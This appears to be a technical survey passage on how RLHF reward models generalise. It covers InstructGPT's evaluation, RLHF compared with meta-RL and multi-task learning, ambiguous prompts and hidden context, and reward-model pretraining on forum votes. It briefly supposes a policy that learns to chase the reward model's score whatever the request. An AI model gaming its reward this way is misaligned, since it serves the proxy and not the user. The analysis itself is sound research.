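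A drop of 2.8 percentage points is small, and 69.6% is not far below the rate at which the labelers agreed with one another. So the reward model had mostly learned preferences that the labelers shared. But they had good reason to share them, since they had all passed the same screening test, worked from the same instructions, and could ask the researchers questions in the same chat room. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the model can predict the preferences of people outside that team. It doesn't show how the model handles new kinds of request, because all five groups worked on the same mixture of requests.

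Better evidence comes from using the reward model outside reinforcement learning, to decide how long to train the models that imitate demonstrations. Validation loss, which measures how well a model predicts held-back demonstrations, started getting worse after one pass through the data, but the reward model's scores and human ratings both kept improving with more passes. The team found that the scores predicted human preferences better than validation loss did, and trained for 16 passes. The reward model was scoring answers to prompts from unfamiliar customers, and its scores agreed with people's judgments, at least on average over the whole mixture of prompts.

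The team also used the reward model to choose the baselines for InstructGPT. Two of the researchers held a competition to find the best text to put before a prompt so that the original GPT-3 would follow instructions, and the winner was the text that led to the highest reward model score. The team also used these scores to choose which versions of two rival models to compare with InstructGPT. Any bias in the scores could therefore affect the baselines as well as InstructGPT, although human labelers made the final comparisons.

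### Evidence about the policy alone

The best-known results measure the policy rather than the reward model. On prompts from new customers, labelers preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The reward model must have been good enough to train on, since labelers also preferred the final policy to a model fine-tuned only on demonstrations. But the reward model was not used to score these test answers, and the policy could have generalised from the training prompts on its own.

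The final evaluation also used a slightly different standard. Labelers had put helpfulness to the user first when labeling the training data, but the team now told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A reward model trained on the earlier comparisons would have learned the earlier priorities and applied them to every kind of request.

The two comparison models were versions of GPT-3 trained on FLAN and T0, collections of public language datasets rewritten as instructions. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time. Much of this gap comes from something other than the learned reward, because a model trained only to imitate demonstrations, with no reward model in its training objective, also beat both. Against this imitation model, the FLAN model won about 30% of comparisons, the T0 model about 27%, and InstructGPT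 about 73%.

Ouyang and colleagues attribute the result to the mix of tasks. Public datasets favour tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. Both public collections covered many tasks, so the result is real-world evidence that, as in the toy example, the choice and proportions of tasks matter more than their number.

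The most suggestive evidence of transfer across tasks is also the weakest, because Ouyang and colleagues chose prompts to illustrate the transfer and did not measure how often it occurs. InstructGPT could answer questions about code and follow instructions in languages other than English, even though both were rare in its training data. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it wrote one in French, while GPT-3 produced more writing prompts. When asked for the same story in Swedish, InstructGPT wrote it mostly in English.

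At least two explanations fit the French story. The reward model may have given high scores to good answers on the few French prompts in training. Or the policy may have learned to follow instructions on English prompts, and this carried over to French, which was already in its pretraining data. The Swedish story is also ambiguous. The reward model may have given high scores to English answers whatever the language of the request, or the policy may have written so much English in training that it defaulted to it. Separating these explanations would require comparing the reward model's scores with human judgments of French and Swedish answers, which the team did not report doing.

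InstructGPT sometimes hedges too much, a fault that is easier to trace to the reward model. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately and listed the factors involved, although the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. Ouyang and colleagues had told labelers to reward answers that admit uncertainty. They suspect that the reward model picked up a preference for hedging from these labelers, and that the policy then learned to hedge even when the answer was obvious. If they are right, the reward model generalised the preference for cautious wording across requests without learning when caution was appropriate.

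## Reading the shared reward model as meta-reinforcement learning

InstructGPT is a single policy trained on many kinds of request and intended to do well on new ones. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) has a similar aim, but whether RLHF is an example of it depends on how the policy identifies its task.

### Learning to adapt

Ordinary reinforcement learning produces a policy for one environment, while meta-RL produces a way of adapting to new ones. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a robot chef. Kitchens have different layouts and keep pots and spices in different cupboards, so a robot trained in a single kitchen would do badly in the next. If developers train it in many kitchens, it can learn how to find its way around a new one, and then needs only a little experience in a customer's kitchen to cook there.

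Each kitchen is a task $M$ from a distribution $p(M)$. Training has two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, $f_\theta$, the robot spends a trial of $H$ episodes in one kitchen and adapts its policy to what happens there. The outer loop adjusts the parameters $\theta$ that control this adaptation, so as to maximise

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\sum_{\tau \in D_{K:H}} G(\tau)\,\Big|\, f_\theta, M\Big]\Big].$$

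Here $D$ is the record of the whole trial, $\tau$ is one episode, and $G(\tau)$ is the total reward from that episode, usually with later rewards counting a little less. $K$ is the number of episodes at the start whose rewards are not counted. When $K=0$ every episode counts, but when $K=1$ the robot can use the first episode to open cupboards without lowering its score.

A 2016 method called RL² does this with memory. Its policy is a recurrent network, which carries a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. At every step the network receives the current situation, its previous action and the reward for that action, and updates the hidden state. The hidden state carries over between episodes and resets only when a new task begins. The network's weights change only in the outer loop, so whatever the policy learns about a particular task has to be in the hidden state.

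Suppose each task is a machine with two levers. One lever gives a reward of 1 on every pull, the other always gives 0, and the rewarding lever is equally likely to be on the left or the right. A trial has three pulls. A policy without memory averages a total reward of 1.5, whatever it does. A policy with memory can pull one lever, see whether it gives a reward, and then stay or switch, which earns $0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.5$ on average. The outer loop can't teach the policy which lever gives the reward, because that changes from machine to machine, but it can teach the policy to use its first pull to find out.

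With only one pull, memory doesn't help, and the best policy averages 0.5. But if a sign on each machine shows which lever pays, a policy that can read the sign earns 3 out of 3 without memory.

### The prompt as the sign on the machine

RLHF resembles the machine with a sign. Papers usually describe RLHF as a bandit problem, as Ouyang and colleagues did, so we have to derive the comparison with meta-RL from the definitions.

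1. Training draws a prompt $x$ from a dataset, and the prompt identifies a task.
2. The reward model with that prompt held fixed, $r(x,\cdot)$, serves as the task's reward function.
3. The policy writes one answer and the trial ends. This means one episode with one action, so $H=1$ and $K=0$.
4. Averaging over prompts turns the meta-RL objective into

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y)\Big].$$

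This is the usual RLHF objective without its KL penalty. Training therefore maximises a single meta-objective across all tasks, the reward model's average score.

| Meta-RL | RLHF |
|---|---|
| Distribution of tasks | Dataset of prompts |
| Reward function of one task | Scores for answers to one prompt |
| Outer loop | Updates to the language model's weights |
| Inner loop | Reading the prompt |
| Trial | One answer |
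| Reward seen during the trial | None |

The second row shows one difference. In a simulated kitchen, a program computes the reward, which is correct by definition. A reward model only predicts what people would prefer, and for many prompts its training data contains no comparisons.

The policy and the reward model are therefore both learners. They have to use the same prompt, the policy to infer what to do and the reward model to infer how to judge what the policy did.

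Suppose a user pastes in a poem and writes "Fix this", meaning the spelling. If the reward model correctly favours spelling corrections, a policy that rewrites the whole poem gets a low score, and training corrects it. If the reward model wrongly favours rewrites, a policy that only corrects the spelling gets the low score, and training teaches it to rewrite poems. The policy may well have interpreted the request better than the reward model at the start, but training still pulls it towards the reward model's interpretation. At the extreme, a policy might learn to aim for a high score from the reward model whatever the request.

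Sharing one reward model across tasks also affects how its errors add up. If the reward model overrates jokes on one kind of prompt and underrates them on another, the two errors push the policy's shared weights in opposite directions and partly cancel. An error that occurs on every kind of prompt pushes the weights in the same direction each time, so its effect accumulates. InstructGPT's hedging may have come from such an error.

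### Why multi-task learning is the better name

The comparison is weakest at the inner loop. In RL², the policy acts, receives a reward and acts again. In RLHF, the reward arrives after the only action, so the policy cannot use it on that task. The reward affects the policy only through the weight update, which belongs to the outer loop. After release, the model usually receives no reward.

Beck and colleagues distinguish multi-task reinforcement learning, where the policy receives a correct description of its task, from meta-RL, where it has to identify the task from experience. Generalisation in the multi-task case is therefore always zero-shot, meaning the policy has to do well at the first attempt. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, likewise say that researchers judge a meta-RL policy after it has had episodes to adapt,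 not on its zero-shot performance. RLHF is multi-task learning by this test.

Stanford's lecture *Multi-Task and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* explains how to combine many tasks into one larger task. Each task gets an identifier, which can be a number, a description in words or a video, and the identifier becomes part of what the policy observes. Ordinary reinforcement learning then applies. The RLHF objective also combines tasks. Averaging over tasks, and then over the prompts within each task, gives the same number as averaging over all the prompts at once, so the objective contains no boundaries between tasks.

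The form of the task identifier strongly affects how well a policy generalises to new tasks. Beck and colleagues point out that if tasks are numbered during training, a policy may have no way to generalise to a number it has never seen. A new description in words, however, is made of familiar parts, so a policy that has learned to write formal letters and cheerful stories has some basis for writing a cheerful letter.

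Goal-conditioned learning is a special case in which the identifier is the desired end state and the reward measures how close the policy gets to it. This works for a robot moving to a point on a map, where a formula can calculate the distance. But a prompt asking for a letter of condolence does not contain the finished letter, so the reward model has to score the result instead.

Still, "multi-task" is an imperfect fit because it assumes a complete task description. Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots that had a complete description. In one version, the policy received the weights on each component of its reward, such as task progress and the penalty for movement. Changing the weights changed the robot's behaviour without further training. A prompt such as "Fix this" is a much less complete description.

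When the description is incomplete, part of the task stays hidden, which is the situation meta-RL addresses. Beck and colleagues explain that the best policy then acts on how probable each possible task is. In RL², the policy updates these probabilities as it receives rewards. In one-step RLHF, it can base them only on the prompt and on what it has learned about what people usually mean. An RLHF policy therefore learns expectations about tasks, as a meta-RL system does, but can't revise them during a task.

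A prompt can also contain examples. When a user supplies two frog stories and wants a third, the policy infers the task from data in its context. This resembles an inner loop, except that the examples are already finished and have no rewards attached, and the policy did not choose them. Beck and colleagues call adaptation to such fixed data meta-supervised learning.

Some researchers use "meta" more loosely. *From Trajectories to Instructions* (2026) proposes a meta-learning method in which the policy adapts to a written task instruction, so it sits between the two categories. In other papers, "meta" refers to the reward rather than the policy. *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning* uses meta-learning to train a reward model that can guide policies on new kinds of data, and *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026)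 applies meta-learning to reward shaping, which adds a further signal to the reward. Sun (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs*, calls RLHF as a whole a form of inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of working out a reward from evidence about what people want.

### Several attempts at the same task

Language models do meet the stricter definition when they act as agents and get more than one attempt. The model's context can then record earlier attempts and their results, and the context serves the same role as the hidden state in RL².

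Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model in this way. The model got up to three attempts at each task. After a failure, it wrote a short reflection on what had gone wrong, which was kept in its context for the next attempt. The objective added up rewards from all the attempts, with each later attempt counting 0.6 times as much as the one before. A first attempt that failed but revealed something useful could therefore still earn credit.

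The next table compares this with the strongest method that trained on separate attempts. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, and Webshop is a simulated online shop.

| Environment | First attempt, standard RL | First attempt, meta-RL | Within three attempts, standard RL | Within three attempts, meta-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
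| Webshop | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

On Minesweeper and Webshop, meta-RL made the first attempt worse and the final result much better, as one would expect from a policy that uses early attempts to gather information. Both methods trained on the same number of attempts, but meta-RL took about twice as long because each attempt could start only after the previous one finished.

The benefit also carried over to tasks outside the training set. Jiang and colleagues trained on four kinds of simulated household chore and tested on two others. The success rate rose from 58.1% with standard RL to 81.0% on chores that involved cooling an object, and from 36.0% to 50.2% on chores that involved moving two objects.

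Those were all chores in the same simulated world, so Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*. They used their method, ORBIT, to train a model on five games, including Hangman and Blackjack, then tested it on mazes and the code-breaking game Mastermind. By the third attempt, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with ORBIT solved 55% of mazes and 59% of Mastermind games. When the same model was trained on the same games but rewarded for single attempts, it solved 45% and 21%. Its Mastermind score was lower than the 27% it achieved before this training. Practice at solving games in one attempt apparently did not improve the model's ability to learn from a failed guess.

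The systems differ in which attempts count toward the reward. ORBIT's reward is the number of successes in three attempts, which corresponds to $K=0$. *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses only the reward from the final attempt, so the model can explore in all the earlier ones without penalty.

Qu and colleagues treat even a single answer as something like meta-RL. A reasoning model may try one approach to a maths problem, abandon it and try another, and they count each attempt as an episode. The model receives no reward between episodes, so it has to detect its own mistakes. In a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, they found that extra episodes often brought it no closer to the answer. On harder problems, stopping early and taking a majority vote over several quick answers often worked better for the same amount of computing. They then added a bonus for each episode, equal to the change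 it made in the probability of a correct final answer. This improved accuracy over the original model by two to three times as much as rewarding only the final answer did.

A rule or a program determined success in the games and maths problems, so none of these results tests a learned reward model in that role. In principle, a reward model could score only the end of a long conversation, because the outer loop passes credit back to the earlier turns. It would not have to identify which early questions were worth asking, but it would have to score the outcome of a whole conversation, whereas most comparison data contains single answers.

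### Which tasks pull hardest

Tasks with larger reward differences have more influence on an average over tasks. For example, suppose two tasks have equally many prompts, with two possible answers to each prompt. If 90% of judges prefer the better answer on the first task and 60% do on the second, the Bradley–Terry model gives reward gaps of $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ and $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$.

Suppose the reference model writes both answers equally often and the KL weight $\beta$ is 0.5. The optimal policy then produces the better answer with odds of $e^{\text{gap}/0.5}$, the square of the odds among the judges. The policy's odds are 81 to 1 for the first task and 2.25 to 1 for the second.

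| Judges who prefer the better answer | Reward gap | How often the policy picks it | Rise in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | 98.8% | 1.07 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 69.2% | 0.08 |

The last column is the reward gap multiplied by how far the policy's rate of picking the better answer rises from 50%. Getting the first task right raises the objective almost 14 times as much as getting the second one right, although the developer gave both tasks the same number of prompts.

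The two tasks share weights, so a habit learned on one can spill over into the other. If the policy could treat the tasks separately, clear preferences would only make its behaviour more decisive. Suppose instead that it has not learned to tell them apart, and that the blunt answer is better on the first task and the gentle answer is better on the second. The average gap in favour of bluntness is $(2.20 - 0.41)/2 = 0.90$, so the best shared policy is blunt 86% of the time on both tasks, even though most judges prefer gentleness on the second. The second task would have to supply about 84% of the prompts to cancel this out.

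This weighting is partly reasonable, because when judges are almost evenly split, nobody has a strong reason to move the model far from where it started. But reward gaps measure how much judges agree, not how much the difference between answers matters. If 90% of judges notice a spelling mistake and 60% notice a wrong drug dose, the gap is more than five times larger for the spelling mistake. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a related problem, in which answers that differ subtly in quality receive almost the same score.

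In ORBIT, a game with larger rewards would have dominated the weight updates, so Lin and colleagues replaced the games' own rewards with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The tasks still do not count equally, because ORBIT compares each set of attempts with the average for a group of such sets on the same task. A task therefore contributes nothing to the update when every set in the group has the same success rate.

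Developers also set the weights directly when they choose the prompts. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, describes taking RLHF prompts from the reward model's own comparison dataset, because unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. The developers also removed prompts about mathematics and competitive programming, which later stages trained with verifiable rewards. In early experiments, keeping the maths prompts had lowered the score on a mathematics competition benchmark by 2%. In effect, the developers gave zero weight to tasks on which they didn't trust the reward model. These precautions are sensible, but they also mean that the reward model had to generalise to new answers and hardly at all to new prompts.

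### Prompts with more than one meaning

So far each prompt has identified one task. Now take a prompt that means task A for 70% of users and task B for the other 30%. On task A, 90% of judges prefer answer 1 to answer 2. On task B, 90% prefer answer 2. If the judges interpret the prompt in the same proportions as the users, the share who choose answer 1 is

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66.$$

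The reward model learns a 66% preference for answer 1, which corresponds to a reward gap of $\log(0.66/0.34)$, or about 0.66 (the two numbers match by coincidence). With $\beta = 0.5$ and a starting policy that gives both answers equally often, the trained policy gives answer 1 about 79% of the time. Users who mean task A get a weaker preference for answer 1 than they have, and most users who mean task B get the answer they like less.

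The fitted reward would also be the same for a clear prompt on which 66% of people preferred answer 1. A developer might want the model to ask a clarifying question only when the prompt is ambiguous, but the reward doesn't distinguish the two cases.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the judges' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the user's real intention or the judge's identity. They prove that if the comparisons cover all pairs of answers equally, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks the answers by how often each one beats the others on average. This is the Borda count, a voting rule that takes into account which answer each person prefers but not how much it matters to them.

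Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college and can mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of value by reading about a grant they can't get, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant is worth $0.2 \times 20 - 0.8 \times 1 = 3.2$ units to the average user. But 80% of the votes go against it, so the reward model learns to give it a lower score. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that when there is hidden context, no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, so replacing the Bradley–Terry model would not solve this.

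They also tested a real case, a public dataset in which some labelers chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The data given to the reward model did not include which instruction applied. They then gave reward models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a language model into giving harmful answers, and counted how often the harmful answer scored higher.

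| Training data | Harmful answer scores higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness votes only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness votes only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model fell between the other two, much as in the 70/30 example. As a remedy, the researchers trained a reward model to output a range of possible scores for each answer, with a wide range when votes conflict. Ranking answers by the low end of the range reduced the harmful choices to 13.4% and left accuracy on helpfulness at 66.2%. This works because caution is the right response to a jailbreak. It would be less useful for the Pell Grant, where the cautious choice could be to say nothing.

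An alternative is to split the reward model's job in two. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, treat a prompt as a partial description of what the user intends, and call the missing part the context. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true reward gap between two answers in the real context $c$. A reward model guesses the context $\hat{c}$ and estimates the gap there, which gives $\hat\Delta_{\hat c}$. The error is then at most

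$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|.$$

The first term measures the reward model's error when it has the right context, and the second measures the error added by guessing the wrong one. In the 70/30 example, suppose the reward model has learned both tasks perfectly but assumes task A when the user means task B. The first term is zero and the second is $2.20 + 2.20$, or about 4.4. The entire error comes from misidentifying the task, so more comparisons on task B would not reduce it for that user.

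Pitis and colleagues measured the first part by building pairs of contexts that reverse the preference. For a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one context called for facts about nutrition and history and the other for the economic impact on the food industry. Without a context, every model scored close to 50%, as expected. With a one-sentence criterion, an existing 13-billion-parameter reward model reached 87.6%, and a smaller one that they trained on such data reached 98.5%. When the context described the user's situation and left the criterion implicit, the existing model's accuracy fell to 77.3%. The cases, generated with GPT-4 Turbo, are deliberately clear, so real requests will be harder. Even so, reward models seem fairly good at applying a stated standard, and much of the difficulty is in working out which standard the user has in mind.

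The simplest way to find out which task the user meant is to ask. In the 70/30 example, a policy that knew the task could pick the better answer for it 98.8% of the time. The user would then prefer the answer they got over the alternative in 89% of cases, compared with 59% for the compromise policy. In meta-RL terms, asking is exploration, and the user's reply is the evidence that identifies the task.

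One-step training gives the policy little reason to explore by asking the user a question. The episode ends with that question, so the reward model must score it before the user replies, and a judge comparing a question with a complete answer may well choose the answer. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that language models often recognise a user's question as ambiguous but by default answer as if it were not, and partly attributes this to the reward signals used in training.

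Two other projects changed the reward. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) has the model give a single response that lists several interpretations, with an answer for each. On ambiguous questions, the reward is the share of accepted answers that the list covers. On clear ones, it penalises invented interpretations. This needs data in which people have already recorded the acceptable answers. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains a model that can ask for clarification before answering, with a reward that includes adjustable penalties, such as one for every word it writes. On one set of questions, the original model asked for clarification too often. After training, it answered directly more often, and its requests for clarification were more common on ambiguous questions.

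## Pretraining on broad preferences: what scale brings and what the base model brings

Asking the user a question can reveal which task they had in mind, but it doesn't help a reward model judge that task if nobody has compared answers to anything like it. The obvious remedy is to collect comparisons on more kinds of request. Question-and-answer websites already hold millions of votes on answers, so several teams have trained reward models first on broad public data and then on purpose-made comparisons. This helps, but unevenly. Reward models also start out as language models, so some of their judgments may come from that earlier training rather than from votes.

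### Forum votes before purpose-made comparisons

An early test came from the AI company Anthropic. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, added a stage between ordinary pretraining on text and training on the comparisons a developer cares about. They called it preference model pretraining, and it used three public sources:

- 5.8 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, where the better answer was the one with more upvotes (with a bonus if the asker had accepted it);
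- 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments, also ranked by upvotes;
- 1.4 million pairs of Wikipedia passages, from before and after an editor reverted suspected vandalism.

They then fine-tuned the models on seven datasets that had little in common with these sources. One was OpenAI's set of votes on Reddit summaries, another tested common sense about everyday events, and the other five tested ethical judgments. With only 500 fine-tuning pairs, the extra pretraining stage clearly raised accuracy for models above about a billion parameters but did nothing for smaller ones. Training on votes about programming questions can apparently reduce the number of summary votes a developer needs. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, but less.

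The gain from the extra training stage depended on combining two losses. When Askell and colleagues used only the comparison loss, the models had an advantage at first but ended up worse than models that had skipped the stage. Adding a loss for predicting the preferred answer word by word fixed this. Text prediction without comparisons made almost no difference. The researchers suspect that comparisons alone teach a network trivial features such as length and word frequency, and that predicting text forces it to keep track of what the answer means.

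The form of the comparisons also mattered. From each pair in which A beat B, they made two new comparisons. In the first, A labelled "GOOD" beat A labelled "BAD", and in the second, B labelled "BAD" beat B labelled "GOOD". On average this raised accuracy by 5 points with 500 fine-tuning pairs and by 2 points with 5,000. Both sides of each new comparison contain the same text, so any part of the score that depends only on the text cancels, as $c(x)$ did for prompts. The network can learn to recognise good answers without ranking all answers on one scale.

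Learning a fixed order is a problem if the next dataset ranks things differently. To test this, the researchers gave 676 two-letter symbols an arbitrary ranking, trained models on scrambled versions of it, and then fine-tuned them on the original. The more scrambled the ranking, the more fine-tuning data the models needed. Beyond a certain amount of scrambling, the earlier training was worse than none. Pretraining on broad preference data can therefore do harm if the people who produced it had preferences that differ from those in the fine-tuning data.

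### Fifteen million votes

Wang, Lin and colleagues, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen group, took the same idea much further in *WorldPM* (2025). They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million StackExchange pairs.

They chose StackExchange after training the 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. On RewardBench, the StackExchange model got 84.4% of comparisons right, the Reddit model 77.0% and the Quora model 69.0%. A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics site did nearly as well as the StackExchange model, at 83.3%. On votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers to their own requests, the mathematics model matched the one trained on all of StackExchange (62.9% against 62.8%).

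Wang, Lin and colleagues conclude that general human preferences transfer between subjects. A more modest explanation is that the network could already roughly tell good answers from bad ones after pretraining, and that almost any careful set of votes would have brought out this ability. The two explanations are hard to separate here. The quality of the votes clearly matters, though, because the same network learned much less from Reddit and Quora.

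The main experiment measured the Bradley–Terry loss on twelve test sets as the amount of training data grew.

| Kind of test | What the reward model has to do | Effect of more training data |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3 sets) | Reject fluent answers that contain errors or miss the point | Loss falls for all three model sizes |
| Objective (6 sets) | Prefer the correct answer in coding, mathematics, knowledge and instruction following | Loss falls consistently only for the largest model |
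| Subjective (3 sets) | Predict the choices of Chatbot Arena users, trained experts or GPT-4 | Loss soon levels off or rises, whatever the size |

On the adversarial sets, the loss followed a power law, so each doubling of the data cut it by about the same proportion. On the objective sets, the smallest model did not improve on any test, while the middle-sized model improved a little on two and got worse on some of the harder ones. So scale does make the reward model more general, but mainly better at detecting mistakes.

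### Why taste did not improve with scale

Wang, Lin and colleagues argue that style explains why a model trained on StackExchange votes appears to fail on a test that rewards length. StackExchange voters like long answers less than many chatbot users do, and the model relied less on length the longer it trained on their votes.

Their training data show how it happened. The model began with a length shortcut like the one in the toy example of stories and summaries. Very early on, it was right about 82% of the pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. Its accuracy on the first group then stayed roughly level, while its accuracy on the second kept rising. Most of the later learning therefore came from pairs that contradicted the shortcut. These pairs were the minority, which may be why the learning took so many votes.

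To test the explanation, the team predicted people's choices from the reward difference and four measures of style: length and the numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. After correcting for style, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on two of the three subjective sets, but more training data still did not improve the results.

The explanation fits the expert ratings worst. These ratings come from HelpSteer2, whose annotators followed detailed guidelines. The loss on them also stayed flat, even though correcting for style hardly changed the results. The team does not settle why, but suspects that StackExchange voters and the HelpSteer2 annotators also disagree about things other than style.

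The scrambling experiment suggests a broader version of that suspicion. Two groups might rank answers differently but agree on the basics, such as that an answer should address the question. If so, a reward model trained on one group's votes would get better at predicting the other group's votes until it had learned the preferences they share. After that, it would learn only the first group's own preferences from more votes. This would produce flat curves even if style had no effect.

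Noise in the test votes can't be the only thing limiting accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter model correctly predicted 62.8% of Chatbot Arena votes after training on 800,000 StackExchange pairs based on forum votes, and 65.5% after training on a similar number of comparisons from RLHFlow, a collection made for training assistants.

Noise may still explain why some of the curves rose. In the earlier example of a 75% vote, the loss is 0.56 at the best reward gap of 1.10 and 0.65 at double that gap, even though the model still ranks the same answer higher. So on a test where people disagree, the loss can rise just because the model becomes more confident. But the correction for style also rescaled the scores, and there was still no improvement.

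### What the forum votes were good for

A developer would normally train WorldPM further on comparisons for an assistant before using it. The next table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the 72-billion-parameter reward model started from WorldPM instead of directly from the language model. All figures include the correction for style.

| Test | 7,000 further comparisons | 100,000 | 800,000 |
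|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics answers | +7.2 | +5.4 | +3.7 |
| Code answers | +8.6 | +2.9 | +1.3 |
| Fluent but wrong answers | +6.6 | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| Chatbot Arena votes | +1.9 | +1.8 | +0.8 |
| Harmlessness | +0.9 | −1.1 | −0.5 |

As in Askell and colleagues' experiments, the benefit was largest when the developer had little data. It also extended to people's subjective choices, as one would expect if the forum votes had taught the network useful features but the wrong order of importance. Harmlessness hardly benefited, perhaps because StackExchange has few requests for help with something dangerous, so its voters rarely had to choose between a refusal and an answer.

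The team also trained a 32-billion-parameter policy with each of two reward models, only one of which started from WorldPM. With that reward model, the policy scored 78.1 on an in-house test of creative writing and 64.5 on code, compared with 73.5 and 56.6 with the other.

Wang, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that large numbers of forum votes helped most with mathematics, code and factual errors, where developers can increasingly use a verifiable reward or look up the answer instead. For matters of taste, they expect better annotation to help more than additional forum data.

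### Learning from answers without votes

The first stage of *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of answers with no indication of which is better.

GRAM is a generative reward model that takes a prompt and two answers and produces a single letter, A or B. The probability of each letter measures the model's preference for that answer. Other generative reward models write out their reasons or apply written criteria. To score a single answer, GRAM compares it with a reference answer, once in each order, and averages the results.

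1. In the first stage, the network reads a prompt and learns to write two different answers to it, one after the other. The researchers took 400,000 pairs from a public preference dataset and ignored the votes.
2. In the second stage, the network reads the prompt and both answers and learns to produce the letter of the preferred one.

Wang, Gan and colleagues argue that writing answers helps a reward model judge them because it teaches the network how answers correspond to prompts. A reward model can often fit comparisons while ignoring the prompt, as the length shortcut showed, but predicting the text of an answer without using the prompt is very hard.

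The second stage also uses label smoothing, which treats each vote as slightly uncertain. With a smoothing factor $\epsilon$, the preferred letter gets a target probability of $1-\epsilon$ instead of 1. Let $d$ be the difference between the network's internal scores for the two letters. The loss is then

$$-(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(d) - \epsilon\log\sigma(-d) = -\log\sigma(d) + \epsilon d,$$

because $\log\sigma(-d) = \log\sigma(d) - d$. The first term on the right is the Bradley–Terry loss, and the second is a penalty on large differences. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the value in the main experiments, the loss on even a unanimous vote is lowest at $\sigma(d) = 0.9$, or $d = \log 9 \approx 2.20$. In effect, the network trains as if one judge in ten had voted the other way.

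All the models in this table started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and used the same preference dataset. The middle column shows their results on new examples from that dataset, and the last column shows their results on RewardBench.

| Reward model | Same dataset | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, one score per answer | 69.3% | 74.1% |
| Generative, produces A or B | 66.8% | 80.0% |
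| Generative, with label smoothing | 67.9% | 80.7% |
| GRAM | 70.4% | 85.1% |

GRAM scores 11.0 points higher on RewardBench than the standard reward model and 5.1 points higher than the plain generative one. The change to a generative format therefore accounts for 5.9 of the 11.0 points. Label smoothing without the first stage, in which the model is trained to write answers, added only 0.7 points, so most of the remaining gain depends on that stage. The standard model beat the plain generative one on familiar data but clearly lost to it on unfamiliar data, so a developer who tested only on familiar data would have chosen the model that generalises worse.

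Some open reward models trained on more or better labelled data scored around 90% on RewardBench, so these models are not the best available. The comparison is still useful because the votes were the same throughout.

A smaller experiment comes close to the test that InstructGPT lacked, in which a whole kind of task is left out of training. The researchers removed all summarisation data from the first stage, then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 votes on summaries. It reached 67.4% accuracy, compared with 56.5% for a model trained only on those votes. When the first-stage data consisted entirely of summaries, accuracy was 74.7%. First-stage training on other tasks therefore gave about 60% of the gain that training on summaries gave (10.9 of 18.2 points). This is good evidence of transfer, although the model still needed some votes on summaries, and the underlying Llama model's pretraining data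 no doubt included many summaries.

### What the starting network contributes

The choice of base model makes a large difference even when the preference data stays the same. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 language models on the same data. Replacing Llama 3, the most popular base model at the time, with the best model of similar size raised the RewardBench score by a relative 3% to 14%.

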